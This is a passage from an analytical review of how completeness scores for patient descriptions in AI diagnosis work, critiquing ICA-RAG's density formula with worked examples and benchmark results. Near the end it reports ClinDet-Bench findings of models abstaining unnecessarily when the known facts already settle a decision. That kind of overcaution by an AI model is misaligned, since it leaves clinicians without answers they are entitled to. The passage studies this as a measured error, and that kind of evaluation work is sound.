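Hao and colleagues conclude that removing distractions helps, but the models' "before" and "after" scores appear to come from different sets of questions. GPT-4o's "before" score of 95.6% on MMLU matches 260 correct answers out of the 272 questions in the original collection. It can't be a score on the 193 retained questions, because 184 correct answers would give 95.3% and 185 would give 95.9%. Its "before" score on MedBullets likewise matches 222 of the original 298 questions but no whole number of the 207 retained. The "after"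 scores fit the retained questions, each of which at least one trainee had answered correctly. These questions are easier on average, so accuracy could have risen even if nobody had removed a sentence.

The trainees' own improvement has the same weakness. Their second round covered 248 questions drawn from the retained ones.

Comparing different ways of shortening the same cases avoids most of this problem. On the JAMA cases, GPT-4o scored 78.7% with the trainees' selection of sentences and 78.9% with its own, although its labels had agreed with theirs only 45.2% of the time. The scores could be this close if different facts can support the same diagnosis, or if GPT-4o kept more of the text. GPT-4o scored only 69.2% with Llama-70B's selection, even though Llama-70B had agreed with the trainees most often, so high agreement with clinicians doesn't guarantee a more useful selection.

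There is cleaner evidence from an earlier generation of models that extra information can hurt. *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) tested models based on Llama 2 on the records of 2,400 real patients with appendicitis, pancreatitis, gallbladder inflammation, or inflamed pouches in the bowel. For the same patients, the models received either all the examination results or only one type, and they usually did best with one type. Compared with receiving all the results, Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis was 21.6 percentage points higher with only the laboratory results and the patient's history, and its accuracy on gallbladder inflammation was 18.5 points higher with only the scan reports.

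The best type of result to include depended on the disease, so no clinician could have used this as a remedy. Changing the order of the same results also moved accuracy by up to 18 points. Removing normal laboratory results generally helped, but these models were bad at reading laboratory results. Llama 2 Chat recognised only 50.1% of high values as high, even with the normal range beside them. These findings describe models from 2023 and shouldn't be assumed to hold for current ones, but they do show that a sentence a doctor would rightly want can make a particular model's diagnosis worse.

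### What the important sentences looked like

The sentences that trainees labelled highly relevant averaged 21.2 words, and the others averaged 15.4. The highly relevant sentences also had lower perplexity (48.7 compared with 61.0), meaning that a language model found them easier to predict. Perplexity varied so much within each group that it would be a poor way to recognise an important sentence. Part of the difference in perplexity may come from length, since a short sentence gives the model fewer words from which to predict the next.

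Important sentences also more often named parts of the body or used words for change, such as "progressive", while the others more often mentioned allergies, smoking and normal findings. Some of these differences reflect real medical content, but a classifier could learn to recognize length and vocabulary instead of importance.

### Clinicians correcting clinicians

Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025), in *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs*, show how much human labels change under review, which few studies do. Their dataset, ArchEHR-QA, has 134 cases, each pairing a question adapted from a public health forum with a real hospital note about a similar patient. Annotators marked every sentence of the note as essential to answering the question, supplementary or not relevant. The notes average about 26 sentences, of which 25.7% are essential and 20.1% supplementary. These shares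 would be lower in the full notes, because the researchers had already cut paragraphs with nothing relevant in them.

These labels concern answering a patient's question, and the diagnosis is often already in the note. In one case, someone asks why their father needed surgery on his aorta. One sentence labeled essential describes the emergency operation that repaired the rupture with a 34-mm tube graft. A doctor trying to diagnose the man before the operation could not have had that sentence.

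In the first review, clinicians accepted 77.1% of the existing labels. A second reviewer then accepted 84.7% of the clinicians' versions. The most common change in both rounds was relabeling a sentence from essential to supplementary. Reviewers in both rounds could see the labels they were checking, which tends to raise agreement, so two people labeling independently would probably have differed more.

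Correcting the human labels changed which AI systems ranked highest. In *Overview of the ArchEHR-QA 2025 Shared Task on Grounded Question Answering*, Soni, Gayen and Demner-Fushman (2025) scored 24 teams' systems on finding the essential sentences, comparing the same choices first with the preliminary labels and then with the corrected ones. The system that had come first, with an F1 score of 60.5%, fell to twelfth with 50.1%. Another rose from sixth to first with 58.8%.

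### Small classifiers and newer models

Some of these teams trained small classifiers, much as ICA-RAG does, but tested them against human labels. Remaki, Violle and colleagues (2025), in *LIMICS at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, used one with 33 million parameters. It found 90% of the essential sentences, but only 36% of the sentences it selected were essential, for an F1 of 51%. Selecting every sentence in the same development cases would have given an F1 of about 44%, so the classifier was only a little better than no selection at all.

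Kovács, Schmitt and Recski (2025), in *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, did better with a classifier that also received the question and the sentences on either side, trained on 58,000 artificial examples. Its F1 was 61%, close to the 63% of Gemma, a language model with 27 billion parameters. It too selected too many sentences, finding 91% of the relevant ones, but fewer than half of its selections were correct. Over-selection matters less when another model will read the chosen sentences afterwards, but in a completeness score it would make descriptions with little information look complete.

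The 2026 round of the competition used 47 test cases. *Neural at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (Majeedi, Gajjala and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system, which scored an F1 of 63.7% using GPT-4.1 and a majority vote over five runs. The six best teams were within three points of each other. *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (Arvan, Haeri and colleagues, 2026) describes the third-place system, which scored 62.9% despite using the newer GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It drafted several answers, then labelled a sentence essential only if the drafts would lack support without it.

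The similar scores suggest that a better model alone doesn't remove the disagreement, though the teams also differed in many other ways. Much of the disagreement is over whether a sentence is essential or only supplementary. The system in *HealthNLP_Retrievers at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) deliberately selected extra sentences, and 58.4% of its choices were essential. The figure rose to 75.7% when supplementary sentences also counted as correct.

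A perfect score is not a realistic target either. When the collection was built, the second reviewer downgraded 323 of the clinicians' essential labels to supplementary, and about 890 essential labels remained at the end. The clinicians' original labels would therefore have had an F1 of at most about 85% against the final ones. This comparison is rough because the 2026 test cases were different, but it leaves a gap of about 20 points that human disagreement of this size doesn't explain.

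### What a doctor should use and what a model does use

If a model can recognise the invented man's dissection without the unequal arm pressures, masking won't label sentence 6 an A. A doctor would still call the sentence critical, because unequal pressures are an objective sign of the disease and protect against a misleading account of the pain. Both labels can be correct, since masking only shows what this model needed to name the disease, and the doctor is judging what evidence a diagnosis should rest on.

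Whether a completeness score should use the clinician's labels or the sentences a model relies on depends on the score's purpose. The sentences a particular model relies on, including odd ones, are relevant to predicting whether that model will get the answer right. The clinician's label is the better guide to whether a description holds enough information, and it stays valid when a hospital replaces the model.

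Some disagreements are plainly model errors. Hao and colleagues report that models often treated extreme but irrelevant laboratory values as important, and sometimes missed subtle clues that the trainees had marked. Researchers can look for such errors without human labels by adding text that should make no difference. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) does this with repeated findings, paraphrases and irrelevant sentences, and counts how often the final diagnosis changes. It changed less often when models ran within an added system called EVD-HARNESS, so at least some of the changes were avoidable.

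The effect of removing text is harder to interpret. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026), models including versions of Claude and GPT rated cases for triage as information arrived in stages. Removing the chief complaint shifted their agreement score, and the shift persisted as more information came in. Removing any one of three later intervals hardly changed the score. The models may have neglected the later evidence, as the title suggests, but the score would also have hardly changed if the remaining text repeated what was removed. Clinicians' labels could help separate these explanations. If an interval held a critical fact that appeared nowhere else and removing it still didn't change the rating, neglect would be the much more likely explanation.

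## How do sentence labels become a completeness score?

ICA-RAG combines the sentence labels into a score for the whole description by averaging. Each sentence gets a weight that depends on its label, and the score is the sum of the weights divided by the largest sum possible for that number of sentences. Jia and colleagues call the result "information completeness" where they define it and "information density" elsewhere in the paper. Density is the more accurate name, because a dense description can still lack the fact that decides the diagnosis.

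### The formula and its range

For a description Q with n sentences, the score is

I(Q) = (α·n_A + β·n_B + γ·n_C) / (α·n),

where n_A, n_B and n_C are the numbers of sentences labelled A, B and C, and α, β and γ are the weights of the three labels. The published weights are 1.0 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.1 for C. Because α is 1, the denominator is simply the number of sentences.

A description in which every sentence is critical scores 1. If every sentence is merely useful, the score is 0.5, and if every sentence is unimportant, it is 0.1. All other descriptions fall between 0.1 and 1. (The paper's warning threshold is also 0.1, so no description can score below it.)

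With these weights, the formula can also be written as

I(Q) = p_A + 0.5·p_B + 0.1·p_C,

where p_A, p_B and p_C are the shares of sentences with each label. Only the proportions matter. Writing out the whole description twice leaves the score unchanged, and a description that consists of one critical sentence gets the maximum score of 1.

Changing a label from C to A adds 0.9 to the sum of the weights, while changing it from C to B adds 0.4, so a critical sentence raises the sum 2.25 times as much as a useful one. Jia and colleagues don't explain why they chose these weights or report results with others. The weights can affect which of two descriptions scores higher. A ten-sentence description with one A and nine Cs scores 0.19, and one with three Bs and seven Cs scores 0.22. If a B were worth 0.3, the second description would score 0.16.

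Schumacher and colleagues used these numbers as penalties, and they could find the missing facts by comparing the summary with the full conversation. ICA-RAG can't do this because it has no fuller account to compare a description with.

### The invented patient's score

Suppose sentences 2 (the tearing pain) and 6 (the unequal arm pressures) of the invented man's description are labelled A. Sentences 1, 3 and 8 (the chest pain, the high blood pressure and the ECG) are labelled B, and the other five are labelled C. These labels are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. The weights add up to 2 × 1.0 + 3 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.1 = 4.0, and dividing this total by the ten sentences gives a score of 0.40.

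Editing the text changes the score as follows:

| Change to the description | Sum of weights | Sentences | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 10 | 0.40 |
| Delete the five C sentences | 3.5 | 5 | 0.70 |
| Add ten more C sentences | 5.0 | 20 | 0.25 |
| Repeat sentence 2 | 5.0 | 11 | 0.45 |
| Delete both A sentences | 2.0 | 8 | 0.25 |
| Delete both A sentences and the five C sentences | 1.5 | 3 | 0.50 |

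Deleting the man's appendix operation, sleep and allergies makes his description score as far more complete, although it contains less information. Adding ten trivial sentences lowers the score to 0.25, and so does deleting the two most telling findings. A doctor could recognise a likely dissection despite the added sentences, but probably not without those two findings.

The last row is the most worrying because it scores 0.50, higher than the full description, which includes both decisive findings. The three remaining sentences describe a 58-year-old man with two hours of chest pain, long-standing high blood pressure and no ST elevation on his ECG. Many diseases fit that description, and nothing in it points clearly to the aorta.

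Punctuation also affects the score. If the doctor had put the five unimportant facts into one sentence, the description would have six sentences and a score of 3.6/6 = 0.60, with the same content.

All these changes follow from a simple rule. Adding a sentence of weight w to a description of n sentences changes its score by

(w − I) / (n + 1),

where I is the score before the addition. The score rises only if the new sentence has more weight than the average sentence already there, so a useful sentence lowers any score above 0.5. Take the trimmed description that scores 0.70, and suppose that a doctor listens to the man's heart, hears a murmur and adds a sentence about it, which is labelled B. The score falls to 4.0/6 = 0.67, even though the doctor has just learned something useful.

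Classifier errors matter less than these effects in this example. At the error rates given earlier for BERT, the man's ten sentences would score about 0.43 on average instead of 0.40.

### Why density is not sufficiency

The formula measures how concentrated the important sentences are, but whether a description is sufficient depends on which facts it contains. Jia and colleagues justify the score by arguing that a model is more likely to diagnose correctly when the input has more critical clues. That is plausible, but it supports counting the clues rather than dividing their number by the length of the text.

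They also call the denominator, α·n, the maximum information completeness. It is the maximum for a text of that length and does not measure how much information this patient's diagnosis requires. Deleting the unequal arm pressures lowers the sum of the weights from 4.0 to 3.0, but it also lowers the denominator from 10 to 9. The score drops only from 0.40 to 0.33 because the formula reduces the maximum along with the amount of information supplied.

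The formula also doesn't account for which decision is being made. The invented man's description has enough information to order a scan but not to choose the treatment, yet its score is 0.40 for both.

### Could density still predict accuracy?

A defender of the score could reply that it only has to work on a hospital's real records, where nobody deletes the critical sentences or adds ten lines of trivia to manipulate the score. If doctors fill in the same template, their records may have similar lengths and similar numbers of routine sentences. When n is the same for every record, dividing by it doesn't change their order, so the densest record also has the largest sum of weights. The score could then predict reasonably well whether the model will diagnose correctly.

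There is some evidence that the completeness score helped identify the records that needed retrieval. On the main collection of Chinese records, the full system had an F1 score of 50.9%. The same model scored 48.8% with step-by-step reasoning and no retrieval, and 48.1% when the decision module was removed and the system retrieved for every record. Choosing records for retrieval at random would probably have given a result close to those two lower figures.

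However, the same module also removes unimportant sentences from the searches, so taking the module out may have made the retrieved text worse. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects. The final F1 also isn't very sensitive to errors in the labels. Replacing BERT with T5, whose labels are less reliable, lowered F1 by only 0.6 percentage points.

Jia and colleagues also print three example records. The model's diagnosis was correct without retrieval for the record that scored 0.63 and correct with retrieval for the one that scored 0.47. The model misdiagnosed the third record, which described a patient with knee pain and scored 0.27. The results follow the order of the scores, as one would hope, but three selected examples can't establish a trend. The collection is also poorly suited to studying insufficient descriptions, because its compilers had screened them out.

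To test the score directly, researchers could score several thousand records from one source, have the model diagnose each without retrieval, and check whether accuracy rises with the score. They should compare patients with the same disease, since doctors may write denser records about diseases that are easy to recognise. The score should also predict accuracy better than word count does. Repeating the test on records from another hospital and on patients' own messages would show how much the result depends on a shared writing style.

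Even a good result would show only that density predicts accuracy. Testing whether density tracks sufficiency requires cases labeled with the point at which the facts become sufficient. Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) provide 1,050 such cases in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, which introduced EVD-HARNESS. They split published case reports into single observations, about 26 per case, and listed nine plausible alternatives to each true diagnosis. Three models from different companies then marked the earliest observation at which the evidence ruled out all nine. Feng and colleagues kept only the cases on which all three models agreed.

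A score that tracks sufficiency should be higher after that point than before it, but ICA-RAG's score could easily be lower. Suppose the first 14 observations average 0.40 and the fifteenth, the decisive one, is labelled A. The score rises to 0.44. If ten routine observations follow, it falls to 0.30, even though the case is still sufficient.

These cases also have weaknesses as a test. Ruling out nine listed diseases is easier than ruling out every possible disease, and models set the boundary between insufficient and sufficient texts. Each later text only adds observations, so it is both longer and more sufficient, and a simple word count would pass the test. Feng and colleagues also made versions with repeated findings or irrelevant text, which help detect this because a sound score should not change when such text is added.

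Watanabe and colleagues separate the amount of information from sufficiency more thoroughly. For their earlier ClinDet-Bench, they removed facts step by step from complete cases, so the amount of information and the chance of a determinable decision fell together. For the newer test, they wrote 120 pairs of short cases. Both cases in a pair lack some facts, but only one is determinable. They then added either a relevant fact or irrelevant text to one case at a time, without changing which case was determinable. In one version the irrelevant text was as short as the added fact, and in others it made the case about two or four times as long. Running a completeness score on these pairs would show directly whether the score responds to sufficiency or to the mix of sentences.

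A third design could use an experiment by Wong and colleagues, who removed one category of information at a time, such as symptoms, laboratory tests or social history, and measured how accurately Llama-3.3-70B made diagnoses from the rest. A good score should fall most for the category whose removal reduces accuracy most, but ICA-RAG's score would rise whenever the removed sentences had below-average weights.

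### Adding the weights without dividing

The simplest repair is to use the sum of the weights without dividing it. Deleting a sentence can then never raise the score, so a description without its decisive findings no longer scores higher than the full one. For the invented man, the sum falls from 4.0 to 2.0 without the two A sentences, and to 1.5 when the C sentences are also removed.

But the sum rewards length, because ten trivial sentences add 1.0, as much as the unequal arm pressures. Setting the weight of C to zero solves that problem and leaves the full description with 3.5 points. Repeating sentence 2 would still raise the total to 4.5, so the system must also count each distinct fact only once.

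With both changes, of the six versions of the description, the four that contain both decisive findings score 3.5 and the two that lack them score 1.5. This order is correct, and ICA-RAG's formula did not produce it.

Counting distinct facts requires a program that can tell whether two sentences state the same fact. "Tearing pain" and "ripping pain" should probably count as one fact. A blood pressure of 178/96 on arrival and one of 90/50 an hour later should count as two, because the drop matters. Simple word matching would probably get both cases wrong.

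The sum also has no natural maximum, so a total of 3.5 doesn't show whether the description has enough facts. A sprained ankle may need very few, while months of unexplained fever may need dozens. Minor facts can still make up for a missing major one, since seven useful facts, none of them decisive, would also score 3.5.

CHADS₂, a medical scoring system used by Watanabe and colleagues, shows why no count can determine whether a description holds enough information. It estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for a previous stroke or brief blockage of blood flow to the brain. A total of two or more means high risk.

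An 80-year-old with heart failure already has two points. The other three items can't lower the total, so two known facts are enough to classify this patient as high risk. Another patient has high blood pressure but neither heart failure nor diabetes, and nobody has recorded the patient's age or any earlier stroke. The total could be anywhere from 1 to 4, so these three known facts don't settle the patient's risk level. Counting known facts would still rank the second description higher. ICA-RAG's formula would give both descriptions a score of 1 if each fact had its own sentence and every sentence were labeled A.

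### Capping the score when an essential fact is missing

Another approach is to stop other facts from making up for a missing essential one. If c is the cap, the rule is

capped score = min(score, c) whenever an essential item is missing.

Suppose that comparing blood pressure in both arms is essential for a patient with tearing chest pain, and that the cap is 0.2. The three-sentence version of the invented man's description leaves out this comparison, but it would still score 0.50 because it also leaves out that the pain was tearing, so the rule would not apply. To lower the score to 0.2, the rule would have to be triggered by something that even a poor description is likely to include, such as the chest pain itself.

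*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) includes a cap of this kind. One item in the rubric grades how well a model's response asks for missing information, on a scale from 1 to 5. A model that fails to ask for something essential gets at most 2, however many other good questions it asks, and gets 1 if the omission concerns an immediate serious risk. The cap doesn't apply if the model used another acceptable way to get what it needed.

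That exception would matter for patient descriptions too. If a CT angiogram has already shown the tear, the missing arm pressures shouldn't make the diagnosis look unsupported. The rubric also gives a model credit for an adequate question even if the patient can't answer it. That is fair when grading the model, but the rule would have to change for descriptions. The fact is still missing, so the description's score should stay capped.

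Jiang and colleagues also flag safety-critical errors separately, and good marks elsewhere can't cancel the flag. Unlike a cap, a flag can identify the problem. A capped score of 0.2 could mean that the description contains almost nothing, or that it is excellent except for one missing measurement, and those situations need different responses. Jiang and colleagues haven't yet tested the rubric, and they state that the limit of 2 has no empirical basis.

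In a review, *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), the same three researchers argue more generally that "safety-critical omissions must act as non-compensable score caps", and that completeness can't be simply the proportion of items covered. Their main evidence comes from *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026).

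Ismail and colleagues had clinicians write five difficult scenarios and 184 criteria for good answers, weighted from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical). A response's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight of all the criteria. This denominator is fixed before anyone reads the response, unlike ICA-RAG's, so lengthening or shortening the response can't change it. GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro met 80–90% of the trivial criteria but only 32–42% of the critical ones.

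This is weaker evidence for caps than it seems. Only ten of the 184 criteria were trivial, and the models did no better on criteria with weights of 3 and 4 than on the critical ones. On a simple proportion of all criteria met, Gemini would score 33%, GPT 36% and Claude 45%, close to their results on the critical criteria alone, so the simple proportion would have hidden very little in this dataset.

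The better argument for a cap is that a single omission can be fatal yet barely lower the score. The criteria weights total 768, or about 154 per scenario, so one critical criterion is worth roughly 3% of an average scenario's total. In the scenario about a pregnant woman with pre-eclampsia (dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy) and severe asthma, all three models failed the central safety criterion, which was to recognise that labetalol, a blood pressure drug, is relatively contraindicated in asthma. A response that missed only that point could still score about 97%. Increasing the criterion's weight reduces the problem, but only a cap or a flag guarantees that other points can't make up for the omission.

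Too many caps can also do harm. A system that treated twenty items as essential for every patient with chest pain would cap the score of almost every description, and its users would soon ignore the result. An item should therefore be essential only if its absence could change what someone does next.

ICA-RAG can't currently apply a cap because its classifier labels only the sentences it receives. If nobody measured the blood pressure in the man's left arm, there is no sentence to label. To apply a cap for that omission, someone must decide beforehand that the measurement belongs in the description.

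## How can a score take account of facts that nobody wrote down?

ICA-RAG's density formula can't detect missing facts. To do that, a program needs an outside reference for what the description should contain, such as a general checklist, a list of the facts needed for one particular disease, or a clinical scoring rule with a fixed set of inputs.

### General checklists

Checklists are the oldest of these remedies. In 2024, radiology researchers were already using language models to check whether the short histories that doctors send with scan requests were complete.

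Medical students learn mnemonics for asking about a symptom. One is OLDCARTS, which stands for onset, location, duration, character, aggravating or relieving factors, radiation (where the pain spreads), timing and severity. In *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination*, Srivastava, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) used it to decide when a patient can be handed over. One model acts as a triage nurse and interviews the patient, while the program keeps a score σ, the number of OLDCARTS fields covered so far. If the model tries to hand over the patient before σ reaches 8, the program sends it back to ask more questions.

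The invented man's description covers five of the eight fields: onset, location, duration, character and radiation. The missing three would add little. The checklist has no field for his long-standing high blood pressure or his unequal arm pressures, so deleting the two sentences that mention them would leave his score at 5.

The same omission can be more dangerous. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) simulates a patient who is vomiting, has diabetes and has skipped insulin, which can lead to a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood. The patient gave clinical information only when asked. The diabetes came up in only one of six conversations before the patient announced an unsafe plan. OLDCARTS has eight fields for describing the symptom and none for other illnesses, so a model could complete them all without learning about the diabetes.

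The gate also counts questions instead of answers. The program ticks a field as soon as the nurse model asks a question tagged with it, before the patient has replied, so "I don't know" counts as much as a precise answer.

Srivastava and colleagues tested the gate on 150 simulated patients made from exam questions. Interviews stopped after 15 turns, even if fields were still missing. The gate raised the average σ from 2.4 to 6.4, but accuracy fell from 38.0% to 32.7%. That difference is eight patients and could be chance, but the result doesn't show that the gate helped. The paper's headline accuracy of 49.3% comes from a version that added five separate diagnostic attempts, where a case counted as correct if any of them named the right disease. Five attempts would score better than one under that rule even if the gate did nothing, so a fair test would also have made five attempts without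 the gate.

A longer checklist doesn't solve the problem. In *MedRoundsQA*, Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues (2026) converted 1,387 written cases into records with 24 slots and entered "NA" wherever the text gave no value. They had already discarded cases whose text didn't give enough information for a diagnosis, so a record can have empty slots and still describe a diagnosable case.

Mohamed and colleagues then had models interview simulated patients with these records. Kimi-K2.5 was the most accurate, at 42%, although it covered only 14% of the slots. Claude Sonnet 4.5 covered 30% and was right 25% of the time. The researchers conclude that filling more slots rarely helps.

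That conclusion is too broad, because the models have different skills. All of them did better when they received the whole record at once. GPT-4o, for example, was right 67% of the time with the record and 32% of the time after an interview in which it filled a tenth of the slots. Some of the facts it missed presumably mattered a great deal, but we can't tell which ones from a count of filled slots.

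### Lists for one disease

A list made for one disease can be more selective. A prompt in *Evaluating the Pre-Consultation Ability of LLMs using Diagnostic Guidelines* (2026) gives an example that appears to be for lung cancer. It includes a persistent cough, coughing up blood, breathlessness, chest pain and unexplained weight loss. It also includes smoking and a family history of the disease, both of which OLDCARTS would omit.

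Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MedConsultBench*, made such lists on a larger scale. They broke 35,792 real online consultations from 17 medical departments into single facts, such as "fever for 3 days" or "no chest pain". For each diagnosis, they chose up to 12 facts that doctors typically use to support it or rule it out, and called this list the Minimal Necessary Information. They found candidates by checking which facts occur together with the diagnosis and by consulting guidelines and textbooks, and clinicians pruned the result. The list can include pertinent negatives, since a fact on it may count against the disease. For a patient with two diseases, the two lists are combined.

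The lists may be limited because they reflect what doctors use in online practice. A patient at home can rarely compare blood pressure in both arms, so such a list could omit the comparison even if it is decisive in a hospital.

The obvious score is the share of listed facts that the model obtained before diagnosing. Qiao and colleagues multiply this share by a bonus for speed:

(listed facts obtained ÷ all listed facts) × (20 ÷ turns taken).

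An interview can last at most 20 turns. A model that obtains every listed fact in 20 turns scores 1, but so does a model that obtains half of them in 10 turns or a quarter of them in 5. This bonus for speed may be reasonable for comparing how efficiently models ask questions, but a safety check should leave it out, because a fast interview that missed most of the list would look complete.

The real consultations scored 1.785 by this formula, and the best of 19 models scored 0.81. The bonus is always at least 1, so that model got at most 81% of the listed facts on average.

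In *DYNAMICDX*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) defined a list for each patient instead of each disease. They built 71 neurological consultations from published case reports with videos of the patients. Annotators marked the test results that had settled each case, either by supporting the diagnosis or by excluding an alternative. The score is the share of these results that the model obtained through the tests it ordered.

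GPT-5.6-luna obtained only 28.9% of the decisive results after watching the videos, and Qwen3.8-flash only 16.3%. When the researchers supplied all the decisive results, the five models' accuracy rose by 39 to 59 percentage points, to between 73.2% and 93.0%. This is good evidence that missing facts caused many of the errors, although even the best model still failed in about one case in fourteen.

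### The list depends on a diagnosis not yet known

Qiao and colleagues use the correct diagnosis to choose the list for a patient, and Li, Guo and colleagues take theirs from the confirmed case. That is fine for testing models, but it doesn't work for a new patient, because the diagnosis would have to be known before the program could decide whether it had enough information to make it.

One way to break the circle is to use the model's own diagnosis. Shin, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *DIPSY*, do this in simulated psychiatric interviews covering 23 disorders. After the model names a disorder, a program looks up the symptoms and other requirements for that disorder and calculates how many of them the interview established. The symptom part is

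S = (2m + o) / (2M + O),

where the interview confirmed m of the M mandatory symptoms and o of the O optional ones. Mandatory symptoms thus count double. The complete score, called Diagnostic Evidence Sufficiency, is

(S + r) / (1 + R),

where the model's final report meets r of the R other requirements, such as how long the symptoms have lasted and whether they interfere with daily life.

Suppose a disorder has two mandatory symptoms, six optional ones and two other requirements, which concern duration and effect on daily life. An interview confirms both mandatory symptoms, three optional ones and the duration, but not the effect on daily life. S is then (4 + 3)/(4 + 6) = 0.7, and the complete score is (0.7 + 1)/3 = 0.57.

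The double weight for mandatory symptoms is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because the formula gives each of the other requirements as much weight as all the symptoms together. If the model established the duration and the effect on daily life but confirmed no symptoms, the score would be (0 + 2)/3 = 0.67. Shin and colleagues treat a diagnosis as supported at 0.5 or above, so this one would pass.

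A wrong diagnosis can also get a perfect score. In one interview, the patient had bipolar II disorder, which involves periods of depression and milder forms of mania. Qwen3 235B had settled on major depression by the seventh turn. Two turns later, the patient described taking on extra work and messaging people unprompted with ideas, which were possible signs of mild mania. The model kept asking about depression, and its final diagnosis of major depression scored 1.00. The score was correct as defined, because the patient did have the symptoms of depression.

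Qwen3 235B gave a wrong but "supported" diagnosis in 19% of interviews, and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 30%.

The same error could occur with the invented man. Suppose nobody compared the blood pressure in his two arms, and the model suspects a heart attack. A list for heart attack would include the ECG, the troponin and his risk factors. Once someone added the troponin, the description could look complete without the arm comparison, because that comparison is on the list for aortic dissection.

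A safer program would combine the lists for every dangerous disease that could explain the complaint. For chest pain, that would include dissection and a blood clot in the lung, whichever diagnosis the model ranked first. The combined list would be longer, and many descriptions would lack items that made no difference for that patient. The program would also have to choose diseases based on the complaint and not only from the model's list of possible diagnoses, since the right disease may be missing from that list. When the models in DYNAMICDX had seen only the video, at least 84% of their lists left out the true cause. Those were hard neurological cases with no history yet, so the figure would probably be lower for ordinary chest pain.

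### What the missing facts could change

In ClinDet-Bench, Watanabe and colleagues avoid the circle by starting from a decision with a fixed rule. Like CHADS₂, many clinical scoring systems compare a total of points with a cut-off. If some findings are missing, a program can still calculate the lowest total, S_min, by giving each missing item its fewest possible points, and the highest total, S_max, by giving each its most. With a cut-off of T, there are three possibilities:

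- The information is complete if S_min = S_max.
- It is incomplete but the decision is determinable if S_min ≥ T or S_max < T.
- The decision is undeterminable if S_min < T ≤ S_max.

In the second case, both ends of the range fall on the same side of the cut-off, so the missing facts can't change the decision.

The HEART score for patients with chest pain shows how this works with two cut-offs. It gives 0 to 2 points each for the history, the ECG, age, risk factors and troponin. A total of 0–3 means low risk, 4–6 moderate and 7 or more high. If the troponin result is missing and everything else is known, the outcome depends on the other four items:

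| Points from the other four items | Possible total | Possible risk | Does troponin matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–2 | Low | No |
| 1 | 1–3 | Low | No |
| 2 | 2–4 | Low or moderate | Yes |
| 3 | 3–5 | Low or moderate | Yes |
| 4 | 4–6 | Moderate | No |
| 5 | 5–7 | Moderate or high | Yes |
| 6 | 6–8 | Moderate or high | Yes |
| 7 | 7–9 | High | No |
| 8 | 8–10 | High | No |

A checklist would give every row a score of four out of five, or 80%. But the missing test could change the risk category in only four of the nine rows. Unlike a percentage, the range also shows which fact someone needs to find.

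*Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) applies the same method to fictional patients with suspected appendicitis. The Alvarado score has eight inputs, including symptoms, examination findings and blood results, and a total of 7 or more means high risk. In one case, a model had made a confident diagnosis without laboratory results. The possible total was 3 to 8, so the known facts could not support a definite conclusion. In another case, the neutrophil count (a measure of one type of white blood cell) was missing, but the possible total was 7 to 9, so the patient was at high risk whatever the count was.

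### Do models recognise when a decision is settled?

Watanabe and colleagues tested this with 94 cases that a physician wrote and checked, covering 16 scoring systems, including CHADS₂. For each case, a model had to answer that the patient met a criterion, that the patient did not meet it, or that the model could not determine which. The researchers tested each model only on the scoring systems it could explain correctly, so ignorance of the rules did not explain any errors.

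All eight models, none of them among the newest now, did almost perfectly with complete information. Their results on incomplete cases were much more uneven. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with a plain prompt and with a cautious one, which told models to reason step by step and to choose "unable to determine" if unsure. (It also warned that mistakes would land the user in prison.)

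| Model | Determinable, plain | Determinable, cautious | Undeterminable, plain | Undeterminable, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85 | 85 | 11 | 57 |
| o3-pro | 97 | 97 | 34 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | 82 | 86 | 57 | 70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 100 | 43 | 67 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93 | 93 | 57 | 77 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81 | 62 | 64 | 86 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89 | 89 | 32 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 72 | 62 | 69 |

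In the undeterminable cases, where the facts do not allow a definite answer, every wrong answer is a premature judgment. With the plain prompt, GPT-5.2 gave a definite answer in 89% of these cases. Mistakes were less common in the determinable cases and were usually excessive abstention, where a model declined to answer even though the known facts settled the question.

Combinations of model and prompt that did better on undeterminable cases tended to do worse on determinable ones (a rank correlation of −0.45). This comparison included a third prompt that only asked for step-by-step reasoning. The researchers conclude that reducing premature judgments inevitably increases unnecessary abstention.

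The cautious prompt improved six of the eight models on undeterminable cases without making them worse on determinable ones, so improving on the first doesn't inevitably harm performance on the second. The other two, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1, improved on undeterminable cases but got worse on determinable ones. Step-by-step reasoning may account for much of the improvement, because GPT-5.2 also reached 57% with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning but didn't mention caution. Each percentage comes from only about 30 cases, so the smaller differences in the table mean little.

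The physician also examined 125 wrong answers from the step-by-step prompt. In 102 (81.6%), the model filled in a missing fact with a plausible value and then reasoned from it. Most often, it treated findings as absent when the case didn't mention them. In another 18, the model abstained or chose the more severe answer because the case was incomplete.

### Treating unmentioned findings as normal

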